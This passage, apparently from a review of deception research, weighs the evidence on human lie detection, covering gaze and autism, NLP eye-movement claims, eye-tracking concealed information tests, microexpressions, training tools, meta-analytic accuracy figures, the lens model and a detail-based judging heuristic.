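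The same person's gaze also changes with the question. People often look away to think, so a witness trying to remember which day she last saw her neighbour may stare at the wall. Embarrassment has a similar effect, and a man describing his debts or a sexual assault may look at the floor throughout an honest account. An interviewer may also make an honest person look away by moving too close or being openly sceptical.

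Gaze is easy to control, at least for a few minutes, so a liar who expects the interviewer to watch his eyes can hold eye contact. Some interviewers know this and also distrust a steady stare.

### Autistic people

Many autistic people avoid eye contact or fidget in ordinary conversation. In *The Brunswik Lens Model*, a review of research on autism and deception, Blackhurst, Warmelink and colleagues (2024) warn that non-autistic observers may mistake these habits for signs of lying. In a police interview or a courtroom, the mistake could change someone's life. In the invented example, an autistic man who looks at the interviewer 20% of the time would be 40 percentage points below the average while telling the truth, a gap far larger than any plausible effect of lying.

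This warning is inferred from the facts that gaze aversion is common among autistic people and that observers associate it with deceit. Those facts don't establish how often observers make the mistake. Eye contact correlates only weakly with judgements of lying, which suggests that gaze alone may not often decide those judgements, although an autistic person may differ from what an interviewer expects in several ways at once.

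Interviewers who want to make allowances for autistic adults have little evidence to guide them. Blackhurst and colleagues describe an earlier review that found 28 studies of deception in autistic people, with an average age of just under 13. None examined how autistic adults behave when they lie, so nobody could say whether an autistic adult's gaze changes at all during a lie, or in which direction.

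### Comparing people with themselves

Comparing each person's eye contact with their own usual level, or baseline, keeps the shy woman and the autistic man from looking suspicious merely because they make less eye contact than others. If everyone's eye contact were constant except when they lied, a drop of 1.5 points would identify every liar.

But a person's eye contact also varies from one passage of an interview to the next. Suppose that in the same example this drift has a standard deviation of 5 points. The interviewer subtracts the person's eye contact in the baseline passage from their eye contact in the passage in question. Because both measurements include drift, the standard deviation of the change is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. The effect size becomes 1.5 / 7.1, or 0.21, and the accuracy rises from 52% to 54%. A baseline long enough to establish the person's habit exactly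 would leave only the drift in the second passage, raising the effect size to 0.30 and the accuracy to 56%.

Those figures assume that nothing changes between the two passages except the lie. Suppose that difficult questions reduce everybody's eye contact by 10 points, and that the interviewer took the baseline from easy questions about the suspect's job. If he treats any drop as a sign of lying, he will accuse about 95 of every 100 liars and about 92 of every 100 truth tellers. To correct for this, he would have to know how much these questions reduce this suspect's eye contact when she answers honestly. A baseline also doesn't help with a liar who deliberately keeps his gaze steady.

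### Looking up and to the right

Many later practitioners of neuro-linguistic programming (NLP) teach that a glance up to the right gives away a lie. Richard Bandler and John Grinder developed NLP in the 1970s as an approach to communication and psychotherapy, according to *Eye movements in response to different cognitive activities measured by eyetracking*. In NLP theory, right-handed people look up to their left when they picture something they remember and up to their right when they picture something they imagine. Bandler and Grinder did not equate imagining with lying, but the later practitioners did.

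Wiseman, Watt and colleagues (2012), in *The Eyes Don't Have It*, tested this in three ways. They first filmed 32 right-handed people, each of whom told one true story and one false one. For the true story, participants put a mobile phone in a desk drawer and then described what else was in the drawer. For the false one, they hid the phone in a pocket or bag, claimed to have put it in the drawer and made up the other contents. Two raters watched the recordings without sound and counted looks to the upper left and upper right, separating glances under a second from longer gazes.

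Participants glanced up to the right 2.8 times a minute when lying and 2.6 times when telling the truth, a difference well within chance. They glanced up to the left less often when lying, 1.7 times a minute compared with 2.4. This was the closest result to support for NLP, but it was not statistically significant either (p = 0.09). With only 32 participants, the study could have missed a small effect. Even if the leftward difference were real, it would correspond to a d of about 0.26 and an accuracy of 55%. Wiseman and colleagues mention an earlier claim of 90% accuracy from four experiments, but its proponents gave no reference.

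The second experiment tested whether learning the NLP pattern helps people detect lies when they judge the whole person instead of counting glances, as an NLP trainer might say practitioners do. Fifty new people watched 32 of the interviews and decided which were lies. The researchers had taught the pattern to 21 of the 50. Those 21 got 16.3 right on average and the other 29 got 16.6, when guessing would give 16. The trained group was also no more confident.

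The third experiment tested real, high-stakes lies using 52 televised appeals for the return of a missing relative. Strong evidence, such as possession of the murder weapon, indicated that 26 of the speakers were lying. Liars and truth tellers glanced up to the right equally often. This is the weakest of the three tests, because the clips of liars averaged only 11 seconds and most speakers must have glanced up very little, if at all. Still, it gives no sign that the pattern appears when the stakes are high.

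### Eye-tracking and recognition

Eye measurements may be more useful for finding out whether someone recognises something. In a concealed information test, an examiner shows a suspect several similar items, such as six knives, one of which was the murder weapon. People respond to something significant with a burst of attention, called an orienting response, which includes a brief widening of the pupils. A suspect who doesn't know which knife the killer used has no reason to react more to it than to the other five, and will react most strongly to it about one time in six. With three independent sets of six items, a suspect who doesn't know the right items would react most strongly to all three in only about one test in 216.

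A concealed information test compares each person's reactions to items of the same kind, shown in the same way. This avoids the differences between people and the mismatched questions that distort comparisons with an ordinary baseline. Police in Japan already use these tests, which traditionally measure breathing, blood pressure and sweating. Most commercial eye-tracking tests instead ask people directly about their own conduct. A concealed information test works only if the culprit noticed the details of the crime and the police kept them secret. It also detects knowledge rather than guilt, so an innocent person who found a stabbing victim would recognise the knife too.

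Foucher and Huckauf (2026), in *Effects of deception on pupils, blinks, fixations, and response times*, tried the method face to face. Each participant wore eye-tracking glasses, secretly chose a number from 1 to 6, and sat opposite a confederate who posed as a mind reader. A screen between them showed the six numbers one at a time, for five seconds each. Depending on the round, participants used only their eyes to try to reveal their number, conceal it, or make the mind reader believe they had chosen a different one. The analysis covered 36 people.

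When participants concealed their number, their pupils had widened by 5.3% about 0.8 seconds after it appeared, compared with 1.4% for other numbers. When they tried to reveal it, the figures at the first peak were 2.4% and 1.4%, a smaller but still significant difference. Pupils therefore widened more for a number that mattered to the participant, whether or not the participant was hiding it.

The result is tentative. Averaged over the first 2.5 seconds, pupil size did not differ significantly between the chosen number and the others. Foucher and Huckauf found the differences by locating the moments when pupils were widest for the chosen number and comparing the numbers at those moments, which makes finding a difference more likely. They did not preregister the analysis or test how often pupil size could be used to identify an individual's number.

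After the cards, the mind reader asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether the number was even. This was more like an interview, and the eyes revealed much less. Neither blinks nor fixations (the pauses when the eyes rest on one spot) differed significantly between true and false answers. Pupils were larger when participants were concealing their number than when they were revealing it, but not when they were faking another number, although both concealing and faking involved lying. Lies took longer, about 2 seconds compared with 1.1 for true answers. But participants had to work out their false answers on the spot, and a suspect with a prepared denial may not hesitate. Participants looked more often at the screen, which showed only an irrelevant card, than at the mind reader's face. Foucher and Huckauf suggest that this made answering take less effort, which fits the idea that people look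 away to think.

Fixations also depend heavily on the display. When cards appeared one at a time, people concealing their number made fewer and longer fixations than people revealing it. *Influence of Stimulus Layout and Social Presence on Deception-Related Eye Movements* (Foucher and Huckauf, 2026) reports two earlier experiments, with 30 and 31 people, that showed the cards in pairs. In those, people concealing their number made more and shorter fixations, probably because they deliberately looked back and forth to avoid dwelling on their own card. *Assessing Deception in Questionnaire Surveys With Eye-Tracking* found that people who lied on questionnaires made more and longer fixations. An examiner can't interpret a long fixation without knowing how people behave on that exact task.

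Blinking is no more consistent. In all three of Foucher and Huckauf's experiments, people concealing their card blinked less than those revealing it, but the difference was significant in only one. In the appeals for missing relatives, liars blinked more than truth tellers.

Most earlier concealed information tests put people alone in front of a screen, whereas a real suspect would have an examiner in the room. In the second of the paired-card experiments, participants did the task in front of a scrambled picture, a video of a man watching them, or the man himself. They found the man in the room the most distracting, but his presence made no significant difference to their fixations or blinks. He only sat and watched, and an examiner who asks questions might have more effect. In the later experiment with the mind reader, Foucher and Huckauf report that concealment affected fixations and blinks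 more when participants looked at the mind reader than at the cards, but a direct comparison found no significant difference, so this may be chance.

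## Brief facial expressions as signs of concealed emotion

Paul Ekman developed the idea of the microexpression in his book *Telling Lies* (1992), where he describes it as a full expression of a hidden emotion that lasts less than a quarter of a second. One example comes from Mary, a psychiatric patient who told her doctor that she no longer felt depressed and asked for a weekend at home. She later admitted that she had planned to kill herself there. When Ekman and Friesen repeatedly played the film of this conversation in slow motion, they saw a complete expression of sadness, which she covered almost at once with a smile.

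Detecting a lie from a brief facial expression depends on four steps: the lie has to arouse an emotion, the liar has to suppress it, the emotion has to appear briefly on the face anyway, and an observer or a camera has to read it correctly. Even if each step succeeded 80% of the time, the method would catch only about 41% of liars. The last three steps can also occur when an honest person is hiding a feeling.

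Liars may fail to suppress an expression completely because some of the facial muscles involved in emotion cannot be fully inhibited. Ten Brinke, Porter and Baker (2011) trace this usual explanation to a suggestion by Charles Darwin. Ekman called these muscles "reliable". Fewer than 15% of the people he tested could deliberately raise the inner corners of their eyebrows, although people do this when they feel sad. He reasoned that someone who can't move a muscle deliberately will also struggle to stop it moving. In *Telling Lies*, he calls this an untested hypothesis and gives exceptions, such as Woody Allen, who raises his inner eyebrows to emphasise a word.

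Ekman's book is more cautious than its reputation suggests. He writes that microexpressions don't occur very often, and that he found few in an experiment in which student nurses lied. Interrupted, or "squelched", expressions were much more common. He also warns that some people conceal their feelings perfectly, so the absence of a microexpression is not evidence of honesty, and that seeing one is not enough to show that someone is lying.

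### Coding facial movements

To find expressions this short, researchers need a systematic way of describing faces. Ekman and Friesen published one in 1978, the Facial Action Coding System. It breaks down all visible facial movement into action units, each the movement of particular muscles. In action unit 1, for example, the central part of the forehead muscle raises the inner corner of the eyebrow.

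Rosenberg explains in *FACS Background* that coders record which action units moved and do not judge emotion. They alternate between watching the recording at normal speed and watching it in slow motion and frame by frame. One minute of video takes about 100 minutes to code, so a ten-minute interview would take nearly 17 hours. This helps explain the appeal of software that extracts action units automatically.

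Researchers then translate combinations of units into emotions. In one scheme, raised cheeks with raised lip corners (units 6 and 12) count as happiness, and eyebrows both raised and drawn together (units 1, 2 and 4) count as fear. Researchers measure an expression's duration from its first visible frame to its last. The traditional range for microexpressions, 1/25 to 1/5 of a second, is only about one to six frames at 30 frames a second, so a disagreement of one frame can decide whether an expression counts as a microexpression.

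Trained coders can agree fairly well on which parts of a face moved. *A psychometric evaluation of the Facial Action Coding System* compared two certified coders on spontaneous expressions provoked by smells, social stress and reminders of smoking, and reported good agreement overall. Agreement about facial movements does not establish what the person felt.

### How often microexpressions occur

*Reading Between the Lies* (Porter and ten Brinke, 2008) reported the first published experiment on microexpressions and deception, almost four decades after Ekman and Friesen's article on leakage. Participants saw disgusting, sad, frightening, happy and neutral pictures, and responded to each with either a genuine expression or a deceptive one, which meant faking an emotion, keeping a neutral face, or covering one emotion with another. The researchers analysed all 104,550 frames of 697 expressions.

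In one study, microexpressions appeared in 2% of the facial expressions, and 22% of the participants produced at least one. Vrij and colleagues put the total at 14, six of them from people whose expressions were genuine. All 14 appeared in only the upper or only the lower half of the face, so none met Ekman's definition, which requires a full-face expression.

The experiment supported the broader idea of leakage. Every participant showed an emotion that didn't match the intended expression at least once, though these lapses lasted longer than a microexpression is supposed to. They were more common when people covered one emotion with another than when their expressions were genuine. Untrained observers who judged the expressions did only slightly better than chance. Dalhousie University (2008) publicised the study with a quote from Porter, who said that if the consequences of a lie are dire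 enough, "the lie will be revealed anyway", because people can't completely control their faces. The experiment doesn't establish this, because participants were responding to pictures and had no serious lie to protect.

Later studies counted microexpressions in more serious situations. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* (Burgoon, 2018) describes an analysis of 78 televised pleas for the return of missing relatives. The deceptive pleaders, about half of the total, showed six microexpressions and the genuine ones showed eight, so treating each as a sign of guilt would have been wrong eight times out of 14. In another study by Porter's group, which examined 1,711 expressions, no microexpression covered the whole face, and only a quarter of the participants showed even a partial one. People expressing remorse showed microexpressions in fewer than 20% of their accounts, with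 no difference between real and fake remorse.

Researchers may have been looking for expressions that were too short. Matsumoto and Hwang (2018), in *Microexpressions Differentiate Truths From Lies About Future Malicious Intent*, point out that nobody had established the traditional 0.2-second limit for microexpressions by measurement. Unconcealed expressions last from about half a second to four seconds, so they propose counting any expression of up to half a second as a microexpression.

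In a mock crime experiment, researchers told 40 of the 77 participants to steal a $100 cheque. An actor in a security uniform questioned each participant before they reached the room with the cheque. Participants whom every interviewer believed could earn up to $80 on top of a basic $20, while those who failed to convince them all had to spend an extra hour filling in a questionnaire. Almost no expressions lasted 0.2 seconds or less, but negative expressions lasting up to 0.4 or 0.5 seconds distinguished liars from truth tellers. Longer expressions seemed to add little, since the difference disappeared when the analysis excluded expressions shorter than a second.

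This is the best evidence so far that short expressions carry information about lying. But Matsumoto and Hwang call the study exploratory, and they tried several time limits, which gave them several chances to find a difference. They also acknowledge that a longer limit may include expressions that nobody was trying to conceal. Because Matsumoto has a commercial interest in the subject, a replication by researchers with no such interest would be especially useful.

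People telling the truth also make short expressions. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Catching a Liar Through Facial Expression of Fear*, timed action unit 20, a sideways stretching of the lips associated with fear. Its median duration was 0.27 seconds in clips of people lying and 0.40 seconds in clips of people telling the truth. Nearly a third of these movements in the lies lasted 0.2 seconds or less, compared with a fifth in the truths. If lies and truths contained equal numbers of these movements, about 62% of the very short ones would come from lies.

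### Smiles and grief

Some of the better results for Ekman's approach concern expressions of ordinary length. The 2003 meta-analysis found no relationship between smiling and lying, but most researchers had counted all smiles together. Ekman (1988) predicted that people who falsely claimed to be enjoying themselves would show more "masking" smiles, which cover a negative feeling. The student nurses in his experiment smiled equally often when lying and when telling the truth, but they showed more felt smiles, in which the muscle around the eye also contracts, when telling the truth and more false smiles when lying.

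The study's design makes this result hard to interpret. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* notes that the nurses watched a pleasant film before the honest interview and a film of amputations and burns before the dishonest one. The interviewer also challenged them in the dishonest interview, asking, for example, whether they were telling the truth. Someone who had just watched an amputation might smile differently even while describing it honestly.

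Similarly, the cues found in televised pleas work only if honest pleaders feel grief and show it. Burgoon reports that ten Brinke and colleagues found that genuine pleaders more often contracted the muscles associated with grief. Deceptive pleaders more often smiled slightly and raised their whole forehead, apparently in a failed attempt to look sad. This fits Ekman's idea that some muscles are hard to control, and these were real lies with very high stakes. But a genuine pleader who was numb with shock might be mistaken for a murderer, and the cues would not help with a burglary suspect, who has no reason to grieve.

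### From face to emotion

A scowl reveals anger only if people usually scowl when they are angry and seldom scowl otherwise. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence on whether the expected expressions of anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise meet both conditions. The review covered more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. Barrett and colleagues found that people make the expected faces more often than chance, but not consistently enough for anyone to diagnose an emotion from a face. People express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations, and a scowl often has nothing to do with emotion.

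Burgoon describes an experiment in which people watched the scene from *The Shining* where Jack Nicholson attacks a bathroom door with an axe. Of the 14 viewers who reported feeling only disgust, one showed the facial action units for disgust. None of the 11 who reported surprise showed the units for surprise.

Basic emotion theory holds that a small set of emotions each have a characteristic expression that all humans share. In its defence, Matsumoto and Hwang maintain that people everywhere produce and recognise these expressions. Ekman thought of anger as a family of related states, probably with several different expressions, so his theory predicts some variety. He and Friesen also argued that every culture has display rules about when to exaggerate, soften or hide a feeling. On this view, an angry person who doesn't scowl may be following these rules.

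Actors trying to convey an emotion should have less reason to hide it. Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements* describes a later study by Barrett and others, who found that actors portrayed the same emotion with different facial expressions and used similar expressions for different emotions. A defender of reading emotion from faces could answer that good actors often play characters who are holding something back.

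The two sides are closer on some movements than this suggests. *Telling Lies* also warns that people lower their brows when they are puzzled or concentrating, and it doesn't count that movement as reliable. They disagree mainly about whether rarer movements, such as raising the inner eyebrows, are reliable signs. Display rules may help defend the theory of basic emotions, but they make it less useful for catching liars, because an interviewer would have to know which rules a suspect was following before concluding anything from his face.

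### From emotion to lie

Even if an interviewer correctly identifies a flash of fear, the suspect may be telling the truth. Ekman called overlooking this possibility the Othello error, after Shakespeare's character, who takes his innocent wife's distress as proof of guilt. *Telling Lies* adds that an innocent suspect may feel angry or disgusted at the accusation, guilty about something else, or delighted at the chance to prove the accuser wrong. Trying to hide any of these feelings may also produce a microexpression.

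One experiment gives Ekman's side some support. In each of 48 pairs of people, one person interviewed the other. The interviewee stole either a watch or a ring, lied about the stolen item and told the truth about the other. Successful liars could earn up to $30, while those who failed got nothing and had to write an essay for 15 minutes. The researchers coded facial expressions of fear, contempt, disgust, anger and sadness, and measured how often the two people smiled at the same time, which they treated as a sign of engagement.

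Negative expressions predicted lying only when they didn't fit what the person was saying and the pair had moderate or high levels of shared smiling. Defenders of emotional cues would expect this, since they object to studies that ignore what the person is saying as well as to studies with low stakes. The study also compared each person's lies with their own truthful statements.

The result does not yet provide a usable test. It held for some pairs but not others, and the researchers did not assign people to smile together, so pairs who did may have differed in other ways. The lie was always about the stolen item, which might have provoked a reaction for other reasons. The expressions did not have to be brief, and someone had to compare them with the speech, so the finding is not specific to microexpressions and does not rest on the face alone.

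Burgoon hypothesizes that liars under pressure initially freeze, which is nearly the opposite of Ekman's hypothesis. In an experiment she describes, software tracked the faces of people taking a concealed information test. When the key items appeared, guilty participants' expressions of disgust, fear, sadness and surprise varied less than those of innocent participants. Burgoon helped develop this account, and it needs independent testing as much as Ekman's does. If she is right, interviewers who look for flashes of emotion may be more likely to suspect the innocent.

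### Training people to read faces

Ekman reported that most people can learn to see very brief expressions with about an hour's practice. The Paul Ekman Group offers such practice in its *Micro Expressions Training Tool*, which takes about 75 minutes, and recommends it for police, security staff and others who have to "evaluate truthfulness and detect deception". American airport screeners have also had training in microexpressions. Researchers can test whether the skill helps people catch liars without settling the disputes about emotion.

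Zloteanu, Bull and colleagues (2020), in *Veracity judgement, not accuracy*, first examined whether people who are good at recognising microexpressions are also good at detecting lies. They used the training tool's test, which flashes each expression for a tenth of a second between two neutral pictures of the same face. The 41 participants identified 65% of the emotions, compared with the 14% expected from guessing among seven. They also watched 20 people describe holidays, half of which were invented, and judged 55% correctly. The correlation between the two skills was 0.002, but the sample was small enough that the study could have missed a modest relationship (95% confidence interval −0.31 to 0.31).

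Their second experiment tested training directly, with 106 new participants. They randomly assigned 39 to emotion-recognition training, using Ekman's tools for microexpressions and for subtle, partial expressions. They told another 38 that they were learning to spot cues to deception, but showed them neutral faces and asked about details such as eye colour. This bogus training controlled for the possibility that any training might make people try harder or feel more suspicious. The other 29 had no training.

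Everyone then judged the holiday videos and 20 others. The speakers in those 20 had watched a film of either a Hawaiian landscape or a surgical operation, and they either described it honestly or pretended they had seen the other film. They could win £10 for lying successfully. The table shows the percentage of each kind of statement that participants judged correctly.

| Training | True holidays | Invented holidays | Honest film descriptions | False film descriptions |
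|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition | 61.3 | 45.6 | 48.5 | 41.3 |
| Bogus | 66.3 | 50.3 | 47.1 | 43.7 |
| None | 64.1 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 42.4 |

The groups did not differ significantly, and the group given bogus training did, if anything, best on the holiday videos. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well different explanations predict the data, favoured no effect of training by about ten to one. Training did not make people more confident either.

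Real training should have helped most with speakers who had watched the operation, because those who lied about it had to hide their disgust. But training did not change accuracy for these speakers or for those who had watched the landscape. Participants judged the first group more accurately than the second (57% compared with 32%), which is consistent with concealed emotion leaving some trace. However, each figure came from only ten videos, and the evidence for the difference was weak once the analysis accounted for how convincing individual speakers were.

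Zloteanu and colleagues did not measure whether the training improved people's recognition of expressions or check the videos for microexpressions, which may have been almost entirely absent. The experiment is therefore a better test of whether the training works in practice than of whether microexpressions are informative when they appear. They also cite a few earlier studies in which training that covered emotions improved lie detection, though they consider such results rare.

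Jordan and colleagues (2019), in *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, had reached the same result with a similar design. They compared Ekman's tool with bogus training and no training, and asked each participant to judge five randomly selected videos of people lying or telling the truth. Five judgements are a very crude measure of one person's ability, but the study compared groups. Those who had used the tool did no better than the others, and overall accuracy was slightly below chance.

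## How accurately people judge lies

The near-chance scores in the microexpression training experiments are typical. Bond and DePaulo pooled 206 reports, dating from 1941 to 2005, in which 24,483 people judged the truths and lies of 4,435 speakers. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time.

The participants in these studies judged strangers on the spot, without training, equipment or any way to check the facts. In a typical study, 41 people each judged 16 statements lasting just under a minute. They could usually hear the speakers as well as see them, so their 54% accuracy may reflect the speakers' words as well as their body language.

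Average accuracy varies little between studies. Of the 292 groups that had to call each statement a lie or a truth, fewer than one in seven averaged more than 60% correct. The best group averaged 73% and the worst 31%, but averages varied most in studies with few judgements, as one would expect from chance.

People judged lies least accurately when they had only body language to go on. They were right 50.5% of the time with silent video, 53.0% with sound alone and 54.0% with video and sound. These averages come from different studies, but experiments that compared the formats directly also found that people did worst with silent video, worse even than with a written transcript. Accuracy did not differ significantly between transcripts, sound alone and video with sound. People's slight ability to detect lies seems to come mainly from the words and the voice.

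Ekman and Friesen predicted that the body would reveal more than the face. Judges did no better than chance whether they saw only the face or only the body. Only nine groups saw the body alone, so this is a weak test.

Judges who had seen the speaker before were slightly more accurate (55.9%) than those who had not (52.3%) in experiments that compared the two.

### Why accuracy on lies alone misleads

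The judges called about 56% of statements true, although in most studies only half were. This truth bias explains why they were right about 61% of the truths and only 47% of the lies, so the gap doesn't mean that they are better at recognising honesty than lying.

Signal detection theory separates a judge's ability from bias. It assumes that each statement seems more or less honest to the judge, who calls it a lie if its apparent honesty falls below a cut-off. Ability (d) is the distance between the average truth and the average lie on this scale, in standard deviations, and bias is the position of the cut-off. Bond and DePaulo put the average d at 0.24. The best possible accuracy, Φ(d/2), is then about 55%, so removing the truth bias would barely improve accuracy.

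A judge with this ability could catch 75% of lies by becoming more suspicious, but she would also mistake about 67% of truths for lies, and her overall accuracy would still be 54%. A training company could therefore make its course look effective by advertising only the 75%. Bond and DePaulo also found that, across studies, groups that caught more lies tended to recognise fewer truths (r = −0.53).

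Confessions give an extreme example. Graham's *Deception detection research* describes an experiment by the communication researcher Timothy Levine. Students played a trivia game for money, each with a partner who was secretly working for Levine. When the experimenter was called away, the partner suggested looking at the answers. An interviewer later asked the students whether they had cheated, and some who had cheated denied it without being told to lie. Levine also persuaded seven honest players to record false confessions.

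Another 127 people then watched some of the interviews. They believed almost everyone who confessed, so they correctly judged 95% of the true confessions but only 12% of the false ones. They had more reason to doubt denials, and they correctly judged 56% of the honest ones and 53% of the lies. The four figures average 54%.

### Professionals, training and exceptional lie catchers

Police officers, judges, customs officials and others whose work exposes them to lies are no better than lay people at detecting them. In 20 comparisons where both groups judged the same statements, the difference in accuracy was close to zero and slightly favoured the lay people (d = −0.025). Across all the studies in the collection, professionals judged 52% of statements to be true and others 56%, so experience may make people more suspicious without making them more accurate.

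The studies test the claim that experienced officers can tell from a suspect's manner whether the suspect is lying. Participants watch short clips of strangers, so the studies don't test how well detectives judge lies when they can ask questions, read the case file and check an alibi.

Graham, citing three meta-analyses, concludes that training improves accuracy moderately at most, leaving people only slightly better than chance. Some of the gain may not come from what the training teaches. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* describes an experiment in which lessons about real cues and lessons about bogus ones both improved accuracy slightly, perhaps because any training makes people try harder. The bogus training for reading emotions, described above, produced no such improvement.

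A few people could still be unusually good at detecting lies, whatever the average. Paul Ekman and the psychologist Maureen O'Sullivan argued that such people exist and called them wizards. Bond and DePaulo think chance most likely explains the high scores that researchers occasionally report. They point out that scores of around 70% come from tests with few statements and from only some of the people tested.

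Chance could easily produce such scores. If 1,000 people, each with a 54% chance of being right about any statement, take a test with 16 statements, about 73 will get at least 12 right, a score of 75% or more. If those 73 take a second test, about five will score that high again. To show that someone is exceptional, researchers would need to test the same person repeatedly, with many new speakers, and allow for how many people they had tested to find that person.

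Accuracy also depends on the speakers. Levine found that some people seem honest and others shifty whether or not they are lying. Confident, friendly, engaged speakers tend to be believed, while hesitant, tense ones are not. People judged videos very accurately when he selected speakers whose manner matched their honesty, and very poorly when he selected speakers whose manner was misleading. He also found a few very poor liars who blushed or laughed uncontrollably, and everyone caught them. A high score on one set of videos may therefore reflect the choice of speakers more than the judge's skill.

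### Wrong cues or weak cues?

People might fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong cues, such as averted eyes, or because the cues to lying are weak. Better instruction should help a great deal with the first problem but can't help with the second. Hartwig and Bond tried to separate these explanations with the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study how people judge something they cannot observe directly. People infer lying from cues, much as a doctor infers a disease from symptoms.

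Hartwig and Bond first examined how speakers' behaviour correlated with judges' verdicts across 153 samples of speakers. Eye contact was only weakly related to the verdicts. People tended to disbelieve speakers who seemed incompetent or ambivalent, or whose stories were implausible or short of detail.

They then compared these correlations with the ones for actual lying. Across 57 cues, the two sets matched fairly well (r = 0.59), and better in studies that measured both (r = 0.72). Judges usually had the direction right but gave the cues far too much weight. The average correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.25 with being judged a liar but only 0.09 with lying. A pleasant face, for instance, had a correlation of −0.44 with being judged a liar and −0.05 with lying.

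The last step combines the cues. The lens model splits accuracy, measured as the correlation between verdicts and the truth, into three factors:

accuracy = (how well cues predict lying) × (how well cues predict verdicts) × (how well the two predictions match)

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The first factor is low if liars and truth tellers behave alike. The second is low if judges use the cues inconsistently, or use something researchers didn't measure. The third is low if judges give the cues the wrong relative weights. Only the third would improve if judges knew more about the cues.

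Raising the third factor from 0.93 to a perfect 1 would increase accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. If judges also became perfectly consistent, accuracy would reach 0.36, the maximum possible with these cues. In 249 studies of other kinds of judgement, cues predicted the right answer with an average correlation of 0.80, and people's accuracy averaged 0.56. The weakness of the cues is therefore the main obstacle to judging lies accurately.

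Hartwig and Bond's figure of 0.93 is uncertain. They could not measure the match directly, so they calculated it by dividing 0.21 by the other two factors. The 0.21 came from the 2006 meta-analysis, which scaled accuracy by how much judges differ from one another, whereas the other factors depend on differences between speakers. The calculation also assumes that the parts of lying and of verdicts that the cues leave unexplained are unrelated to each other. Using values typical of other fields, Hartwig and Bond get a match of between 0.73 and 0.86. At 0.73, perfect knowledge of the cues would raise accuracy to about 0.27, a more worthwhile gain, but accuracy would still be poor.

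Many of the cues were also verbal cues or general impressions, so the good match doesn't mean people read body language well. For example, people strongly linked fidgeting with objects to lying (r = 0.49), but the real correlation was about zero.

### Do people detect lies unconsciously?

If people use better cues than they can name, they might also sense lies that they fail to report. Some evidence supports this. Hartwig and Bond cite a meta-analysis in which people felt more confident after hearing a truth than after hearing a lie, whether they judged the statement true or false. In a study of close relationships, people's verdicts were inaccurate, yet they reported feeling more suspicious when they watched lies. Other researchers have found that people separate lies from truths better when asked indirect questions, such as whether a speaker is having to think hard, than when asked who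 is lying.

Van ’t Veer, Gallucci and colleagues (2015) looked for a bodily sign of this intuition in *Unconscious deception detection measured by finger skin temperature and indirect veracity judgments*. They measured the finger temperature of 155 people while they watched others lie or tell the truth about their identity. Skin tends to cool under stress, and earlier research had linked warmth with trust, so the researchers predicted that fingers would cool more when people watched a liar. The study was a registered report. Reviewers accepted the methods and planned analysis before the researchers collected the data, so the researchers could not choose whichever analysis gave the most striking result.

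Each participant watched two three-minute videos without knowing why, then answered questions about the speakers. They then watched two more, knowing that the speakers might be lying. Participants' fingers generally cooled slightly during the videos. In the first pair, their fingers were 0.10°C colder after a truth teller than after a liar, the opposite of the prediction. In the second pair, they were 0.08°C warmer after a truth teller. This reversal fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), and van ’t Veer and colleagues call the result inconclusive. Finger temperature did not predict how much participants liked or trusted a speaker, or whether they judged the speaker correctly.

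The ratings gave clearer results. On a seven-point scale, participants rated liars 4.7 on average for likeability and truth tellers 5.1, and the gap for trustworthiness was similar. When asked directly who was telling the truth, they were right 53% of the time for the first pair of videos and 57% for the second.

Comparing the ratings with the verdicts unfairly favours intuition over conscious judgement, as van ’t Veer and colleagues acknowledge. A seven-point rating can register a slight doubt that a yes-or-no answer hides. The gaps in the ratings correspond to a d of roughly 0.3, so sorting speakers by likeability would be right about 56% of the time, much the same as asking participants directly who was lying. Participants also rated the speakers before giving their verdicts, so the ratings may have influenced the verdicts. Intuition may pick up some signs of lying, but it depends on the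 same weak cues as conscious judgement.

### Judging the detail in a story

People judge lies more accurately when they use a stronger cue and ignore the rest. Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested this in nine studies, reported in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*. Under their rule, people judge only how detailed an account is, including how fully it describes people, places, actions and times, and treat more detail as a sign of truth.

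In two of the studies, 338 people read handwritten accounts in which students described what they had just been doing on campus. Half the accounts came from students who had just staged the theft of an exam and were hiding it. Readers who rated honesty, using any cue they liked, rated the true and false accounts almost the same. Those who rated only detail rated the true accounts much higher, although nobody had told them that any of the accounts were lies.

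Verschuere and colleagues then averaged the ratings for each account and looked for the cut-off that best separated true accounts from false ones. They tested the cut-off from each study on the ratings from the other. Using ratings of detail, they classified 65% and 67% of the accounts correctly, compared with 50% and 52% using ratings of honesty. Averaging many people's ratings removes much of their individual error, so a single reader would probably do worse.

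In two later studies that measured individual accuracy, people who used only detail were right 59% and 66% of the time, respectively. People who also considered three other cues, such as whether speakers admitted forgetting things, were right 54% and 59% of the time. In a small test with live interviews, four interviewers scored 44 people for detail and believed anyone who scored at least 6 out of 10. They were right about 91% of the truth tellers and 67% of the liars.

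The rule works only if the cue differs between liars and truth tellers. When other participants watched videos and rated how much the speakers looked away, their ratings barely distinguished liars from truth tellers. Trained coders confirmed that the true campus accounts contained more checkable details than the false ones (d = 0.69), so readers were noticing a real difference, though it might not exist in other material. The truth tellers were describing something recent and had no reason to hold back, unlike an honest witness with a poor memory or an innocent suspect whose lawyer has advised silence. A liar who knows the rule can also add invented details.

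Few people would think of the rule themselves. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 people how 17 features of a story relate to lying. 35% said that liars give less detail, and 37% said that they give more. On average, participants were right about 5.5 of the 17 features. Their beliefs may not reflect how they judge, since Hartwig and Bond found that people tend to disbelieve accounts with little detail.

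The participants then judged eight short accounts of bad experiences, half of them invented. They were right about 59% of the truths and 38% of the lies, slightly worse than chance overall. Those who knew more about verbal cues found true accounts a little more credible (r = 0.14), but they were no more sceptical of false ones. The abstract reports a link between knowledge and accuracy in judging true accounts, but the link was not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

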